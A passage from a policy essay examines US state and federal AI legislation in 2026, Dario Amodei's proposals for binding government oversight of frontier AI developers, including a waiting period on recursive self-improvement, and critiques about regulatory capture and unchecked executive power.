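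California's SB 53 has much smaller penalties. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), the law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It also requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes. The whistleblower protections may matter more than the fine, because employees are often the only people who know about a breach.

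SB 53 also lets the state punish a developer that departs from its own published framework. This gives a company's promises some legal force, but the company still writes them and can revise them if it publishes the changes and its reasons. thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its scaling policy as a separate document. If companies generally do this, the framework the law enforces may commit them to less than the policy they advertise.

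New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements and sets up an oversight office. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Reporter Rebecca Kern, cited by Broadband Breakfast, said Anthropic and OpenAI had helped shape both laws before they passed. Legislators need technical advice, and the companies have the most expertise to offer, but a company will rarely suggest a rule it would find hard to follow.

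A company that can't change a state law can ask Congress to override it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would have stopped states from adding new duties on audits, risk disclosure and incident reports. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, released an outline in November 2026 that would instead let stronger state laws survive and allow federal officials to order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards.

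Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed something more like removal from office. AI companies would need a ten-year federal charter, and Congress would have to approve the charter of any company worth at least $1 billion. A company that expected to reapply would have a reason to behave well, much as a first-term Brazilian mayor does. But the threat of losing a charter is weak if the country can't manage without the company that holds it.

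### What Amodei asked for

Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 asks Congress for restraints that his company could not undo. He rejects stopping or pausing AI development, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, because AI could do a great deal of good, and because he believes that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. That leaves the decision with Anthropic. But he is convinced that developers now need to slow down, and he proposes five principles for legislation. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, give the details:

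1. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models, and the government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators, who could come from the government or from licensed private bodies.
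4. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build later ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait.
5. An agency would set thresholds of capability and block any model that crossed one without matching safeguards.

In passages that thezvi quotes, Amodei says that states should mostly be free to go further than the federal law, and that companies should remain liable for harm they carelessly cause even if they obeyed that law.

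The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build their own successors. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. If a new generation of models takes 120 days to build and must then wait 75 days before helping with the next, each generation takes 195 days, about 60 per cent longer than without the wait. If AI cut the building time to 15 days, the same wait would make each generation take six times as long. However fast building became, the wait would limit development to about five generations a year. The rule would therefore have little effect at today's speeds but a large one if development accelerated sharply. It would work only if somebody could verify compliance and companies could not evade it by describing a significantly better model as only slightly better.

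Anthropic says it has already taken some of these steps. It will wait 14 days before using a model that advances the frontier to make later models more capable, though safety and security work is exempt. It has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. It also says it has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models.

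### What a request for restraint proves

Powerful people rarely ask for limits on their own power, so it is informative when they do. Amodei knows much more about Anthropic's models than the public does. If he wants the government to be able to block them, that is some evidence both that they are dangerous and that he takes the danger seriously.

How strongly a company's request for regulation suggests that it sincerely fears its own technology depends on how likely an insincere company would be to make the same request. Suppose we initially think there is an even chance that the company is sincere. If 80 per cent of sincere companies and 20 per cent of insincere ones would ask for regulation, a request raises the probability of sincerity to 80 per cent. But if the rules would also hurt the company's rivals, perhaps 60 per cent of insincere companies would ask, and the request would raise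 the probability to only about 57 per cent.

Actions that are expensive for a company are better evidence than essays. Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in so close a race. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can confirm the new one. It concedes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and did so in its stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the day the essay came out, though index funds had to buy the stock that day for other reasons.

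A company's private proposals are also revealing. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill that Anthropic showed congressional staff before it leaked in October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state rules. Two days after the full text surfaced, an Anthropic official said the company would change that part. The November essay calls for considerably more. Anthropic may have changed its mind, or the draft may have been what it thought Congress would pass. We will know more when the company has to support or oppose a strict bill that might become law.

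The request doesn't restrain anyone, however sincere it is. When Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens, he asked his sailors to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he begged to be released. Asking would have been useless without the rope, or if he could have untied it himself. Anthropic's 14-day wait has the same weakness, because Anthropic can undo it. Amodei seems to agree, since he writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

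### Who should set the pace?

David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House and now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. VandeHei and Allen quote him saying that the rules would impose fixed costs that big companies can absorb and small ones can't. In Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he compares federal testing to the office where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicts that China would win while American models were held up for testing.

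Sacks is right that fixed costs fall hardest on smaller companies. If complying costs $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.1 per cent of it, while one with revenue of $100 million spends half. But the size of this problem depends on whom the law covers. Anthropic's June framework would have applied only to developers that trained very large models and also had AI revenue above $500 million or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. That would spare start-ups, but a mid-sized challenger with revenue just over $500 million would still spend almost 10 per cent of it on compliance. Anthropic may want to slow down challengers of that size more than any other companies.

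A law that suits Anthropic could still be good. Airlines with good safety records presumably benefit from safety rules too. The charge of regulatory capture is a reason to examine how each rule affects competitors, and to let people other than Anthropic write the rules.

Karpf makes roughly this argument from the other side of politics. He believes Amodei is sincere, but thinks Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic and that he would revise them if they hindered the company. Karpf doesn't want the industry to shape its own regulation, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the commission could already do much more with its existing powers. Karpf wrote in September, when Amodei's evaluators were voluntary. The November essay proposes that Congress make them compulsory, which meets part of Karpf's objection, but Amodei is still drawing up the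 list.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, thought in September that the AI companies should take the lead. *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) quotes him calling Congress "obviously less qualified" than the people building AI. He pointed out that the companies disagreed about what the guardrails should be, and said they could halt their work at any time. He also feared that hasty rules would let China get ahead. Later that month, he still hoped the guardrails would be voluntary (Stan, 2026, *'I hope it's voluntary'*).

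The argument from expertise resembles that of Plato's visitor and has the same weakness. Engineers know better than legislators how a model works, but that doesn't make them better judges of how much danger other people should have to accept. Representative Ted Lieu replied, in Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech*, that on Johnson's reasoning Congress could never regulate medicine or aeroplanes. When legislators lack expertise, they usually set up an agency and hire experts. Amodei, who runs one of the AI companies, also weakens the case for deferring to their expertise by saying that voluntary commitments are not enough.

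### What restrains the government?

If Congress did what Amodei wants, officials could decide which AI models exist. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that Amodei spends pages on how to align AI and none on how to align the officials who could switch it off. The objection is fair under the symmetry assumption. Amodei's suggested agency is part of the Commerce Department, whose head the president can fire at will.

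Trump has said that AI needs no guardrail except a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country has one. He thereby exempts himself from suspicion and, in effect, AI companies from oversight. Like any ruler, a clever president depends on other people's reports, and he will leave his powers to a successor who may be neither strong nor smart.

Critics complain that the US government has controlled the release of AI models in 2026 without published standards. An executive order of 2 June provides for classified tests of AI models, according to AGORA's summary, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The framework for reviewing frontier models under the order is also confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on 9 September, a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework and objected to a secret process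 that gives the government priority access.

The framework is officially voluntary, but a company that wants federal contracts or export licences may not feel free to refuse. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published test for bioweapons knowledge could help people make bioweapons. The government could keep the test questions secret and still publish what it tests for, who decides, and how a company can appeal. Otherwise outsiders cannot tell whether a model is late because it failed a test or because its maker annoyed the president. Priority access is also risky, because exclusive control of the strongest systems is one of the routes to a coup that Davidson and his co-authors describe.

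Presidents can also influence companies without formal power over them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November and got his job back eleven days later, after Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors. Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI companies need, and the administration decides which of those chips Nvidia may sell to China. When a government and a company can do each other favours on this scale, either may be slow to restrain the other.

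The restraints on the president also have weaknesses. He can revoke an executive order at any time. If he misused the review to punish a company, that would probably count as an official act, so he would have at least presumptive immunity from prosecution. The company could sue, but it may choose not to if it depends on the government's goodwill.

Congress may become a stronger check in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at 259 or more in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so any law that limits the president's discretion over AI will need either many Republican votes or his signature. Committees can issue subpoenas without either, and could use them to learn what the confidential framework requires.
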